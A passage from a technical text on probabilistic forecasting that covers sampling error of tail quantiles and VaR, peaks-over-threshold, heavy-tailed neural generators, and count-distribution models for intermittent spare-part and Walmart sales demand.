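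Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026), in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, make up for the shortage of data by fitting a noncausal model to the observed prices and training the network on long paths simulated from it. The network can therefore learn only the bubbles that the fitted model implies, and its forecast still depends on a parametric model even though it comes from simulated samples. On US natural gas prices, the network gave better forecast distributions than other ways of computing them from the same noncausal model. After comparisons with conventional Gaussian models, Dumitrescu and colleagues attributed part of the gain to the heavy-tailed noncausal model.

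## How many observations a rare-event estimate needs

A bank with two years of daily returns has about 500 observations. About five of the losses should lie beyond the 99% quantile, but about 60% of such samples contain no loss beyond the 99.9% quantile. To estimate the rarer quantile, the bank has to assume something about the shape of the tail. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate has an error that more data will not remove. An estimate made without the assumption varies more from sample to sample. Which error is larger depends on the number of observations, n. The calculations below first treat the observations as independent draws from one distribution.

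### The standard error of a quantile

The simplest non-parametric estimate is the empirical quantile, read directly from the sorted observations as in historical simulation. Its standard error, the typical variation from sample to sample, can be derived in two steps.

Let q be the true quantile at level p. Each observation falls at or below q with probability p, so the share of the sample that does so has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 observations and p = 0.99, that is 0.31 percentage points. The second step turns this error in probability into an error in value. Near q, moving up by a small distance d raises the cumulative probability by f(q) × d, where f is the density. Dividing by f(q) therefore gives

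standard error of the empirical quantile = √(p(1 − p)/n) / f(q).

The standard error of an estimated quantile is large in the tail because its formula divides by the density, which is low there. For n Gaussian observations with standard deviation σ, the standard error is 3.73σ/√n at the 99% quantile and 9.39σ/√n at the 99.9% quantile.

The Gaussian formula estimates the quantile as the sample mean plus z sample standard deviations, with z = 2.33 or 3.09. If the data are Gaussian, the sample mean has variance σ²/n, the sample standard deviation has variance of about σ²/(2n), and the two are independent. Hence

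standard error of the Gaussian formula = σ√((1 + z²/2)/n),

which is 1.93σ/√n at 99% and 2.40σ/√n at 99.9%. Both variances shrink in proportion to 1/n, so their ratio tells us how many more observations the empirical quantile needs for the same precision. It needs 3.8 times as many at 99% and 15 times as many at 99.9%.

The next table gives the number of observations needed for the standard error to fall to 5% of the true quantile. It includes the earlier heavy-tailed example, Student-t data with 5 degrees of freedom. The Student-t formula in the table estimates the centre, scale and degrees of freedom by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable.

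| Data | Estimate | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | Gaussian formula | 270 | 240 |
| Gaussian | Empirical | 1,030 | 3,700 |
| Student-t | Student-t formula | 990 | 3,800 |
| Student-t | Empirical | 2,900 | 20,100 |

For daily returns, 20,100 observations take about 80 years of trading to collect, and 3,800 take about 15 years. The Gaussian formula has no row for Student-t data because no sample is large enough. As n grows, its estimate settles 11% below the true 99% quantile and 32% below the true 99.9% quantile.

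### When the wrong Gaussian is more accurate

In a small sample, an estimator that converges to the wrong value can still be more accurate than one that doesn't. Accuracy is usually measured by the mean squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance, so a lower variance can outweigh the bias.

Take Student-t data with 5 degrees of freedom again, and measure everything in standard deviations of the data. The true 99% quantile is 2.606 and the Gaussian formula settles at 2.326, so its bias is −0.280 and its squared bias is 0.0785. Heavy tails also make the sample standard deviation less reliable. Its variance is about (κ − 1)/(4n), where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean in standard deviations. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 and this Student-t has 9, so the variance of the Gaussian estimate is (1 + 2z²)/n, or 11.8/n. The empirical quantile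 has almost no bias in large samples, and the density at the true quantile is 0.0141, which gives a variance of 0.0099/0.0141², or 49.9/n. The two mean squared errors are equal when

11.8/n + 0.0785 = 49.9/n,

which happens at just under 490 observations. With fewer, the wrong Gaussian has the smaller mean squared error. With more, the empirical quantile does. The table shows the square roots of the mean squared errors.

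| Observations | Gaussian formula | Empirical quantile | Student-t formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The Gaussian and empirical estimates have equal mean squared errors at about 490 observations, or roughly two years of daily returns. At 500 observations, most of the Gaussian's error is bias towards too small a loss, whereas the empirical quantile errs in both directions. A regulator who cares about undercapitalized banks might therefore prefer the empirical estimate even well below 490 observations. The Student-t formula is better than both at every sample size in the table, but only because the data follow a Student-t distribution.

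### Where the large-sample formula fails

The formula for the empirical quantile assumes that the density is nearly constant over the range where the estimate is likely to fall, which requires a fair number of observations beyond the quantile. A sample of 500 has about five observations beyond the 99% quantile, and either the fifth-largest or the sixth-largest value is a reasonable estimate of that quantile. The root mean squared error is about 0.35 for the fifth-largest and 0.31 for the sixth-largest, compared with 0.32 for the Gaussian. The crossover at 490 is therefore approximate and depends on how the software defines a quantile.

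At 99.9% the same calculation puts the crossover at about 470 observations, but this figure is not reliable because in 62% of samples of that size, no observation reaches the true quantile. A forecaster needs about 3,000 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one value beyond that quantile, compared with 300 for the 99% quantile.

Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, simulated 20 million samples for each of several sample sizes, which gives a check on the formula. For a 99% VaR and Student-t returns with 5 degrees of freedom, the formula gives a standard error of 16% of the true value at 300 observations and 8.6% at 1,000, compared with 18% and 9% in the simulations. At 300 observations, the formula also implies a symmetric 99% range from 0.60 to 1.40 times the true VaR, but the simulated range was skewed upward, from 0.72 to 1.70 times.

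An exact result for the probability of an exceedance holds for any continuous distribution. If a bank uses the fifth-largest of 500 independent losses as its 1% VaR, the true chance of a larger loss the next day lies between 0.3% and 2.0% in 95% of samples. In a similar calculation by Danielsson and Zhou for 1,000 observations, losses exceed a VaR estimate at the low end of its plausible range with probability 1.62% instead of 1%.

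### Errors in real returns, and the cost of dependence

VaR figures usually appear without a margin of error, although Jorion (1996) warned in *Risk2* that sampling variation affects them. Danielsson and Zhou measured that variation on American stocks from 1926 to 2014. They cut each stock's history into samples, estimated VaR by historical simulation and resampled blocks of consecutive days to see how much the estimate varied. The table gives the results relative to the estimate.

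| Days in the sample | Standard error, 99% VaR | 99% range, 99% VaR | Standard error, 90% VaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 21% | 0.65 to 1.49 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 0.74 to 1.35 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 7% | 0.84 to 1.20 | 5% |

If observations were independent, the standard error should fall by a factor of about four when the sample grows from 300 to 5,000 days, but it fell by a factor of three. Differences between the stocks in the two groups may explain part of the smaller drop, but dependence between days would have the same effect.

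Dependence matters because extreme days come in clusters, and a second extreme day in the same cluster adds less information than one from a separate episode. If ρ(k) is the correlation between exceedances k days apart, n dependent days estimate the exceedance rate about as precisely as

n / (1 + 2[ρ(1) + ρ(2) + …])

independent ones. Take the earlier example in which one day in five is turbulent, with a standard deviation of 3% instead of 1%. The 99% quantile of all days together is 4.9%. Practically only turbulent days reach it, each with a probability of 5%. If turbulent spells last 20 days on average and begin and end at random, 1,000 days are worth about 450 independent ones. If they last 100 days on average, 1,000 days are worth only about 135.

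A GARCH model recovers much of this loss because its standardized residuals are close to independent, so nearly all of them count as separate observations. But the forecaster also has to estimate the parameters of the variance equation, which adds error.

### Peaks over threshold

Peaks over threshold is a compromise between the empirical quantile and a full parametric family. The forecaster chooses a high threshold u, keeps the empirical distribution below it and fits a formula only to the excesses, the amounts by which observations exceed u. The formula is the generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale β and a shape ξ:

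P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

If ξ is positive, the chance of exceeding x eventually falls as a power law, in proportion to x^(−1/ξ). The tail index is 1/ξ, which for a Student-t distribution equals the degrees of freedom. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit.

*Dynamic VaR models and the Peaks over Threshold method* (Bee and Miorelli, 2010) sets out the limit theorem that motivates using this family. For essentially all common continuous distributions, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The forecaster therefore assumes much less than someone who fits a Student-t to all the data, although the theorem doesn't guarantee a good approximation at any particular threshold.

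If N of the n observations exceed u, the chance of exceeding a value x above u is roughly N/n times the generalized Pareto probability of an excess larger than x − u. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for x gives the quantile:

q = u + (β/ξ) × [(n(1 − p)/N)^(−ξ) − 1].

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 observations exceed a threshold of 1.56 standard deviations, and the fit gives β = 0.6 and ξ = 0.15. The 99% quantile is 1.56 + 4 × (5^0.15 − 1) = 2.65, and the 99.9% quantile is 1.56 + 4 × (50^0.15 − 1) = 4.75. These are close to the true values of 2.61 and 4.57 for the Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom. The formula also gives quantiles beyond the largest observation.

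The main weakness of the estimate is the shape parameter ξ. Its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√N, or 0.16 with 50 excesses, so values from 0 to 0.3 are all plausible. If β stays at 0.6, raising ξ from 0 to 0.3 moves the 99% quantile only from 2.53 to 2.80, but the 99.9% quantile from 3.91 to 6.03. Errors in β tend to offset errors in ξ, which narrows these ranges somewhat. The standard errors below include this effect and are for 1,000 observations, in standard deviations of the data.

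| Estimate | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical | 0.22 | about 1.0 |
| Peaks over threshold | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Student-t formula, correct family | 0.13 | 0.44 |

The method improves very little on the empirical quantile at 99% and somewhat more at 99.9%, where its estimate is still rough. The empirical figure at 99.9% is only indicative, because the sample is expected to contain just one exceedance. Most of the Student-t formula's precision comes from using the middle of the distribution to estimate the tail, which is safe only when the same distribution family fits both.

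Bee and Miorelli describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off between variance and bias. A threshold at the 99% quantile would leave ten excesses in the example and more than double the standard error of ξ. A lower threshold keeps more data, but the excesses may be far from their limiting shape. Danielsson and Zhou suggest estimating VaR at 90%, where it is more precise, and scaling it up to 99%, but the bias can be large. For the Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom, the limiting power law would multiply the 90% quantile by 10^(1/5), or 1.58, while the true ratio is 2.28.

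Dependence is a problem here too, because the excesses of a GARCH process cluster. Bee and Miorelli therefore recommend dividing losses by a volatility forecast before fitting the tail, an approach that also performed best in the NASDAQ comparison by Kuester and colleagues. Bee and Miorelli tested it on 15 shares, currencies and indices from March 2004 to May 2009, which includes the financial crisis. At high VaR levels, peaks over threshold and historical simulation both did well when the volatility forecast was a weighted average of recent squared losses, so good results did not require a fitted tail. In both methods, the volatility forecast let the VaR react quickly when the crisis began.

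### What more simulation can and cannot fix

If the next outcome and n past observations are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the next outcome exceeds all the past observations with probability 1/(n + 1). A one-step forecast that resamples 500 past errors assigns zero probability to an error larger than all of them, however many draws it uses, but the true probability is 1/501.

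Conformal prediction has the same limit in a more explicit form. For an upper bound at level p, the forecaster sorts n past errors, takes the one with rank (n + 1)p, rounded up, and adds it to the forecast. If that rank is n + 1, no such error exists, and the only guaranteed bound is infinity. Finite bounds therefore exist only up to level n/(n + 1), so a 99% bound needs at least 99 errors and a 99.9% bound needs at least 999. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of past errors, so a bound built from the minimum number can still cover too little. With 99 errors, the actual coverage of the 99% bound is below 97% in one set out of 20.

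Simulated paths can also be too few. If a model generates 100 paths, there is a 90% chance that none of them goes beyond the model's own 99.9% quantile. The largest path then gives almost no information about where that quantile lies. The forecaster can fix this by generating more paths, limited only by computing time.

The standard-error formula shows how much error comes from limited observations and how much from limited draws. Suppose a forecaster fits a Student-t to 1,000 observations and reads the 99.9% quantile from simulated draws. The fitted quantile has a standard error of 0.44 standard deviations. With 10,000 draws, the simulation adds an independent error of 0.32, for a total of 0.55. With a million draws, the simulation error is 0.03 and the total is 0.45. Reducing the total below 0.44 requires more observations or a better-justified assumption about the tail.

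### Generators that start from Gaussian noise

Many neural generators produce samples without specifying a distribution family. A normalizing flow passes random noise through a chain of invertible transformations. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in small steps, then generates samples by starting from pure noise. Flow matching, a related method, learns the velocity at which noise should move towards data. All three usually start from Gaussian noise, which can restrict the tail of the generated distribution even when the network is otherwise very flexible.

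The restriction comes from a limit on how steep the transformation is. A function T is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies |T(a) − T(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for all a and b. Then |T(z)| ≤ |T(0)| + L|z|, so an output beyond x requires a noise value beyond (x − |T(0)|)/L. Apart from a shift, the output tail can be no heavier than that of a Gaussian with standard deviation L. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved more generally that a Lipschitz map turns any light-tailed input into a light-tailed output. A distribution is light-tailed in this sense if the expected value of e^(λX) is finite for some positive λ, as it is for an exponential distribution.

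This result applied to several popular flows as first implemented, including Real-NVP, MAF and Glow. In one experiment, Jaini and colleagues trained Real-NVP on data with a tail coefficient of 0.81, where a larger coefficient means a heavier tail. The noise had a coefficient of 0.15, and so did the trained model's output.

To turn Gaussian noise into the Student-t outcomes in the earlier table, the map must send 2.33 to 2.61, 3.09 to 4.57 and 3.72 to 7.50. Its average slope is 2.6 over the first interval and 4.7 over the second, and the slope keeps rising without limit farther out. A network with a maximum slope of 5 could reproduce the 99.99% quantile and still have a light tail beyond it, so the theorem does not rule out a good 99.9% quantile. In practice, a network has to learn these steep slopes from the few observations in the tail.

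One remedy is to start from heavy-tailed noise. Jaini and colleagues used a Student-t whose degrees of freedom the flow learns during training. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (Pandey, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) also uses Student-t noise, for diffusion models and flow matching, but the user tunes the degrees of freedom. On high-resolution American weather data, these models reproduced the tails better than standard Gaussian diffusion. Another remedy, used in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024), is to keep the Gaussian noise and add a non-Lipschitz final transformation.

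Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, instead transforms each value x to sign(x) × log(1 + |x|) before training and applies the inverse to the generator's output. The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which is light enough for a standard network to produce, and the inverse restores the power law. In a benchmark with ten variables, tail indices from 1.5 to 2.5 and 10,000 training observations, the median relative error for the average loss beyond the 99% quantile was 23%, compared with 42% to 88% for three other methods designed for heavy tails. On real stock-portfolio returns, the method only matched the best of its rivals. Even in the benchmark, a 23% error after 10,000 independent observations is large for someone who has to set capital using the estimate.

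Heavy-tailed noise may also make training harder. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) derives error bounds for diffusion models with Gaussian noise and with noise from a heavy-tailed stable distribution. In the stable-noise model, the error from starting at pure noise falls exponentially with the number of steps, but the training errors accumulate over the steps. In the paper's experiments, models with Gaussian noise could outperform the heavy-tailed ones. The bounds use total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. An error confined to the outermost 0.1% of the distribution changes this distance by at most 0.001, so we can learn little about a 99.9% quantile from the bounds.

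Whatever the noise, heavy-tailed data are harder to learn from. A diffusion model has to estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log density. *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (2026) gives a rate at which the squared error of a score estimate falls with n,

n^(−(γ + 1)/(d + γ + 1)),

where γ is the tail index and d the number of variables. For a path of ten days, d is 10. Halving the error then takes about 6 times as many observations if the tail index is 5, and about 20 times as many if it is 2.

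### DeepLévy and the problem of testing the far tail

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLévy*, build heavy tails into a forecasting network by having its output head produce a mixture of three stable distributions. Each has a stability index α, which is 2 for a Gaussian. When α is below 2, the tail follows a power law with index α and the variance is infinite. Each component also has a skewness, a scale and a location, and all of these can change with the recent history of the series.

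Stable distributions generally have no closed-form density, which makes maximum-likelihood training difficult. They do have a formula for the characteristic function, the expected value of e^(iτY), and its values at all frequencies τ determine the distribution. For each outcome y, DeepLévy minimizes the weighted squared difference between the forecast's characteristic function and e^(iτy) over a grid of frequencies. It gives less weight to high frequencies, where noise dominates.

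Yang and colleagues tested the network on hourly Bitcoin returns, daily COVID-19 cases and simulated stable series, and the table shows averages over the three. The tail score is a version of the CRPS that counts only the regions below each forecast's own 10% quantile and above its 90% quantile.

| Output | CRPS | Tail score | Outcomes below the 99.5% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 0.317 | 0.583 | 93.2% |
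| Student-t | 0.271 | 0.502 | 95.4% |
| Mixture of three Student-t | 0.266 | 0.479 | 96.5% |
| DeepLévy | 0.293 | 0.461 | 97.6% |

DeepLévy has the best tail results, but its CRPS is 10% worse than the Student-t mixture's. Replacing a Gaussian with a Student-t mixture lowers the tail score by 0.104, and replacing that mixture with stable distributions lowers it by only another 0.018.

Even this small lead is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can lower its tail score by widening its forecasts. They also used only 100 simulated paths per forecast, which they say makes coverage at the 99.5% level noisy, and which also makes it too low. If a perfect forecaster draws 100 values, the outcome still exceeds all of them one time in 101, so a 99.5% quantile read from those draws has an expected coverage of at most 99.0%. A forecaster can get closer to 99.5% by making the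 tail heavier than it really is. A breakdown of the Bitcoin results by volatility doesn't help, because DeepLévy's coverage is between 95.4% and 97.1% in the three groups but 97.9% overall, which is impossible if the groups include all the forecasts.

The real test data also favoured stable distributions, because Yang and colleagues kept only segments with pronounced heavy tails, with average estimated tail indices of 1.58 for Bitcoin and 1.43 for COVID-19. The American stocks that Danielsson and Zhou studied had an average tail index of 3.31. A stable distribution with α below 2 has too heavy a tail for such a stock, and would overstate the loss more at more extreme quantiles.

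## Spare parts and shop sales: counts with many zeros

Demand for a spare part comes in whole units and can stay at zero for weeks, a pattern forecasters call intermittent. Intermittent demand is common in the aerospace, car and military sectors. Syntetos, Babai and Gardner (2015), in *Forecasting intermittent inventory demands*, cite an estimate that intermittent items can make up 60% of a company's stock by value. Stock levels for these items depend on high quantiles of demand.

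### A 99% stock level for a slow-moving part

Suppose that weekly demand for a part has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2. Counts whose variance is larger than their mean are overdispersed, and the usual model for them is the negative binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = [Γ(n + x) / (Γ(n) x!)] × πⁿ × (1 − π)ˣ.

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The mean is n(1 − π)/π and the variance is the mean divided by π, so here π = 0.25 and n = 1/6. The chance of a week without demand is 0.25^(1/6), or 79%. The chances of one, two and three units are 9.9%, 4.3% and 2.4%, and the chances of larger demands fall slowly. Demand is at most six units in 98.8% of weeks and at most seven in 99.2%, so the 99% stock level is 7.

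A Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a standard deviation of 1.41. Zero is 0.35 standard deviations below the mean, so the Gaussian puts 36% of its probability on negative demand. Its 99% quantile is 0.5 + 2.33 × 1.41 = 3.79, which a manager would round up to a stock of 4. Demand exceeds 4 in 2.6% of weeks instead of the intended 1%. For a 99.9% level, the Gaussian gives a stock of 5, but the correct stock is 13. A stock of 5 runs out in 1.7% of weeks, 17 times as often as intended.

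Counting the probability of negative values as probability of zero, as Gneiting and colleagues did for wind speeds, leaves the upper quantiles unchanged. It also gives only a 36% chance of no demand, less than half the true figure.

### What each count family can represent

The Poisson distribution describes the number of independent events that occur at a constant rate. Its one parameter, λ, is both its mean and its variance, so overdispersed counts need another distribution, such as the negative binomial. Syntetos and colleagues give one interpretation of the negative binomial, in which orders arrive as a Poisson process and the size of each order is random.

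The zero-inflated Poisson sets demand to zero with probability ω and otherwise draws it from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Matching the example's mean and variance requires ω = 0.857 and λ = 3.5. Under this model, most weeks have no demand, and the rest typically have three or four units. The distribution has two peaks, which a negative binomial cannot have.

The Tweedie family has a variance of φμ^ρ, where μ is the mean. *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (Damato, Azzimonti and Corani, 2025) explains that for ρ between 1 and 2, a Tweedie variable is the sum of a Poisson number of gamma-distributed amounts. With ρ = 1.5, the example corresponds to an average of one order every four weeks, with exponentially distributed sizes averaging two units. The amounts are continuous, so the forecaster rounds them to whole units.

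The table compares the families for the same part. All have a mean of 0.5, and all except the Poisson have a variance of 2 (for the Tweedie, this is the variance before rounding).

| Distribution | Weeks without demand | 90% level | 95% level | 99% level | 99.9% level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative binomial (correct) | 79% | 2 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Gaussian, rounded up | 36% | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
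| Poisson | 61% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 86% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Tweedie, ρ = 1.5 | 82% | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

The Poisson gives lower stock levels than the Gaussian throughout because its variance is too small. That matters more here than restricting forecasts to whole, non-negative numbers. The tails of the Tweedie and the negative binomial both fall roughly exponentially, so neither suits an item with rare, very large orders, although Damato and colleagues call the Tweedie heavy-tailed.

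### How large the Gaussian's errors are

In *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes*, Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2019) measured the error of Gaussian point forecasts for many kinds of count series. Their basic model is the integer autoregression (INAR), in which each unit in the current count survives to the next period with probability α and a random number of new units arrives, as with customers in a queue. For each process, they compared forecasts from the true model with forecasts from a Gaussian autoregression that had the same mean, variance and autocorrelation. They rounded the Gaussian forecasts up to whole numbers. They repeated the comparison with overdispersed and zero-inflated arrivals, dependence on two past values, counts with an upper limit, and series with trend and seasonality.

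When α was 0.8 and the mean count was between 1 and 5, the Gaussian forecast's average absolute error for the median was 1.5 to 3 times the unavoidable error. The ratio fell towards 1 as the mean count rose, because a Poisson distribution with a large mean is nearly Gaussian. It was also lower when successive counts were less correlated.

Part of this error comes from rounding up. When α is 0.8, the mean is 2.5 and the last count was 2, the Gaussian forecast is 2.1, which rounds up to 3, while the true median is 2. Using 3 instead of 2 raises the average absolute error from 0.61 to 1.05. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 2 and avoided this increase.

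The Gaussian's 95% quantile was usually too high. For means up to 10, demand exceeded it, on average, by less than half as much as it exceeded the correct quantile. A manager who used the Gaussian quantile would seldom run out but would hold too much stock. At the 99% and 99.5% levels, the Gaussian was more often too low, and rounding to the nearest whole number would lower these forecasts further. The 95% forecast was also too low when arrivals were overdispersed and the mean was large. In the stocking example, the Gaussian also gives too much stock at 90% and too little at 99%.

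Homburg and colleagues also fitted both models to simulated data, because forecasters have to estimate the parameters in practice. For data with trend and seasonality, the count model gave the exact median at least 70% of the time, and the Gaussian model about 40% at best. More data did little to improve the Gaussian model. For strongly autocorrelated counts with means up to 10, even simple exponential smoothing gave better central forecasts than the Gaussian model.

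The approximation is therefore tolerable for the median when the mean is above about 10, or above a somewhat lower value if autocorrelation is weak. For high quantiles, Homburg and colleagues advise using a count model whenever the mean is 10 or less, and they found biased Gaussian forecasts at every mean they considered. The approximation improves when demand is summed over many items. If 100 parts like the one in the example have independent demand, their total has a mean of 50 and a variance of 200. The Gaussian 99% level is then 83, and the correct level is about 88.

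In a follow-up, *Analysis and Forecasting of Risk in Count Processes* (2021), Homburg, Weiß and colleagues extended the comparison to five risk measures and concluded that Gaussian forecasts substantially distort them. One is expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst 1% of cases. It depends on the whole tail, so the Gaussian's error is larger than for a single quantile. In the stocking example, the average demand in the worst 1% of weeks is 9.7 units, and the Gaussian gives 4.3.

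### Checking calibration when most outcomes are zero

A correct count forecast can look badly calibrated because a whole-number quantile usually covers more than its stated level. In the example, the true median is 0, and 79% of outcomes are at or below it. The true 90% quantile is 2, which covers 93.6%. The excess is large when most outcomes are zero.

The ordinary PIT histogram has the same problem. The PIT value F(y) is 0.794 for every week without demand, so 79% of the values are identical and none are lower.

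In 2009, Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed a fix that Paul and Meyer later programmed in R. The forecaster spreads each outcome evenly over the interval from F(y − 1) to F(y), instead of placing it at F(y). The interval's width is the probability the forecast gave to that outcome. A zero covers the interval from 0 to 0.794, and a one covers 0.794 to 0.893. Averaging over all outcomes gives the histogram. If 79.4% of outcomes are zeros, each contributes 0.1/0.794 to a bin of width 0.1 within the zeros' interval, so the bin holds exactly 10%.

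An alternative, also available in the R function *pit_histogram_sample*, draws one random point from each interval. Its histogram is also flat on average but changes with every run. Czado, Gneiting and Held's version is called non-randomized because it doesn't use random draws.

The table shows the long-run histograms for the example, first with the correct forecast and then with a Poisson forecast that has the right mean.

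| Bin | Ordinary PIT, correct forecast | Non-randomized, correct forecast | Non-randomized, Poisson forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the six bins from 0 to 0.6 | 0% | 10% | 13.1% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0% | 10% | 3.9% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 79.4% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 9.9% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 10.7% | 10% | 11.0% |

The Poisson forecast has too many outcomes on the left, because it gives zero too little probability, and too few in the middle. The last bin looks almost right, but the top 1% of the range, from 0.99 to 1, holds 5.6% of outcomes, which is a serious error. Below the probability that the forecast gives to zero, the bars are level whatever the data, so seven or eight of the ten bars may show only whether the share of zeros is correct. A forecaster setting stock levels needs fine bins at the right end.

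### Resampling past demand

Willemain, Smart and Schwarz's *A new approach to forecasting intermittent demand for service parts inventories* (2004) presents a bootstrap for spare parts that does not require choosing a distribution family. It forecasts total demand over the lead time, the period between ordering new stock and receiving it. Syntetos and colleagues set out the steps.

The forecaster first estimates two probabilities from the item's history: the chance of demand after a period without any, and the chance after a period with some. Starting from the latest period, a simulation uses these probabilities to generate a sequence of periods with and without demand. For each period with demand, it draws a past order size X at random, then alters or "jitters" it so that sizes absent from the history can occur. With Z a random draw from a standard Gaussian, the new size is

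1 + INT(X + Z√X),

where INT removes the fraction. If the result is zero or negative, the simulation keeps X. The sum over the lead time is one possible total, and many repetitions give the forecast distribution.

Suppose that demand follows a quiet month 20% of the time and a busy month 40% of the time. If last month was quiet, there is a 51% chance of no demand over a three-month lead time. In one simulated path, the second month has demand, the simulation draws a past order of 4, and Z is 0.8, so the new size is 1 + INT(5.6) = 6.

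The jittering formula is biased upward. If customers have only ever ordered one unit at a time, half of the simulated orders are for two or more, and the average is 1.7. For larger orders, the formula adds about half a unit on average. Smart Software, which owns the patent, told Syntetos and colleagues that its commercial version differs from the published algorithm in several important ways, so the bias may not affect its customers.

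McCabe, Martin and Harris (2010), in *Efficient Probabilistic Forecasts for Counts*, kept the INAR model's rule for survivors but assumed no particular distribution for arrivals. If g(r) is the probability of r arrivals, the forecaster chooses α and the values g(0), g(1), g(2), ... to make the observed series as probable as possible. The forecast for the next count combines the binomial distribution of survivors with the estimated distribution of arrivals. They proved that, without further assumptions about the arrivals, no other regular estimator of the forecast distribution is more precise in large samples.

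The result for large samples does not show how many observations a forecaster needs. McCabe and colleagues simulated series with α = 0.6 and compared their method, which leaves the arrival distribution free, with one that assumes Poisson arrivals. Even when the arrivals were actually negative binomial, the free distribution's mean squared error with 100 observations was 2.6 to 4.1 times that of the Poisson method. The free distribution was more accurate overall with 500 observations, but it needed 1,000 to be more accurate in the upper 10% tail. These arrivals were only mildly overdispersed, with a variance 1.4 times the mean, so the Poisson assumption was not far wrong. For a part like the one in the stocking example, the free distribution would probably need fewer observations to be more accurate.

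McCabe and colleagues also applied their method to 480 counts of partly hidden sell orders for Deutsche Telekom shares, taken every ten minutes. There were no orders in 48% of the periods, but the forecast for the next period gave zero a probability of only 32%, because orders often survive from one period to the next. The pooled distribution of past counts would not have reflected this dependence.

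### Bootstraps against simple parametric methods

Willemain, Smart and Schwarz reported that their bootstrap was more accurate than exponential smoothing and Croston's method, which smooths the order sizes and the intervals between orders separately. Gardner and Koehler objected in 2005 that the comparison used the wrong lead-time distributions for both of those methods.

Syntetos and colleagues repeated the comparison with those errors corrected, using weekly sales of 4,076 costume jewellery items and monthly demand for 3,055 electronic spare parts. They tested exponential smoothing, Croston's method and a less biased version of Croston's method, using each to supply the mean and variance of a negative binomial distribution. They then simulated stock control with these forecasts rather than scoring them directly, and recorded the money tied up in stock, the share of ordering cycles without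 a shortage, and the value of unfilled orders.

On the jewellery data, the bootstrap was slightly better. With $175,000 of stock, it avoided shortages in about one percentage point more of the cycles. On the electronics data, with €35 million of stock, the bootstrap left €2.2 million of orders unfilled, compared with €1.4 million for exponential smoothing with a negative binomial, even though the longer lead times and more numerous outliers should have favoured a method that doesn't assume a fixed family of distributions. The bootstrap achieved a slightly higher service level only when investment was above about €48 million.

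Short histories probably explain much of this. The test began after 24 months, and the median part had demand about every 2.6 months, so the bootstrap had around nine past order sizes to draw from. Syntetos and colleagues report that Zhou and Viswanathan, who tested another bootstrap in 2011, also found parametric methods more accurate on real data and attributed this to the lack of history.

The parametric methods also had trouble meeting their targets. On the electronics data, exponential smoothing with a 99% target avoided shortages in only 95% of cycles. Syntetos and colleagues attribute such gaps to errors in the estimated parameters. *On the performance of adjusted bootstrapping methods for intermittent demand forecasting* describes both kinds of method as often missing their targets.

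Teunter and Duncan (2009), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, judged bootstrapping more favourably, using data from Britain's Royal Air Force. Both Croston's method and a bootstrap clearly beat exponential smoothing. However, as Syntetos and colleagues point out, Teunter and Duncan used the bootstrap only to estimate a mean and a variance, then set stock levels with a Gaussian. Their result therefore cannot show any advantage from letting the data determine the distribution's shape.

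### Walmart's sales and the M5 competition

The largest public test of sales distributions is the M5 uncertainty competition of 2020. Entrants had to forecast nine quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, for 42,840 series of Walmart's unit sales, which ranged from one product in one shop to the company's total (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021, *The M5 uncertainty competition*).

*Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues) reports that many of the top entries used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. But for single products in single shops, where about 73% of the series were intermittent, a negative binomial model won. The model, described in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021), came sixth of 909 entries overall.

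The model divides each day's sales by a seasonal factor that accounts for the weekday, the month, holidays and the days on which US states pay out food benefits. It applies exponential smoothing to the result, then multiplies the smoothed value by the next day's factor to get that day's mean. The variance is a constant multiple of the mean. To forecast several days ahead, the model simulates 10,000 paths, drawing each day's sales from a negative binomial distribution, so the forecast is both sample-based and parametric.

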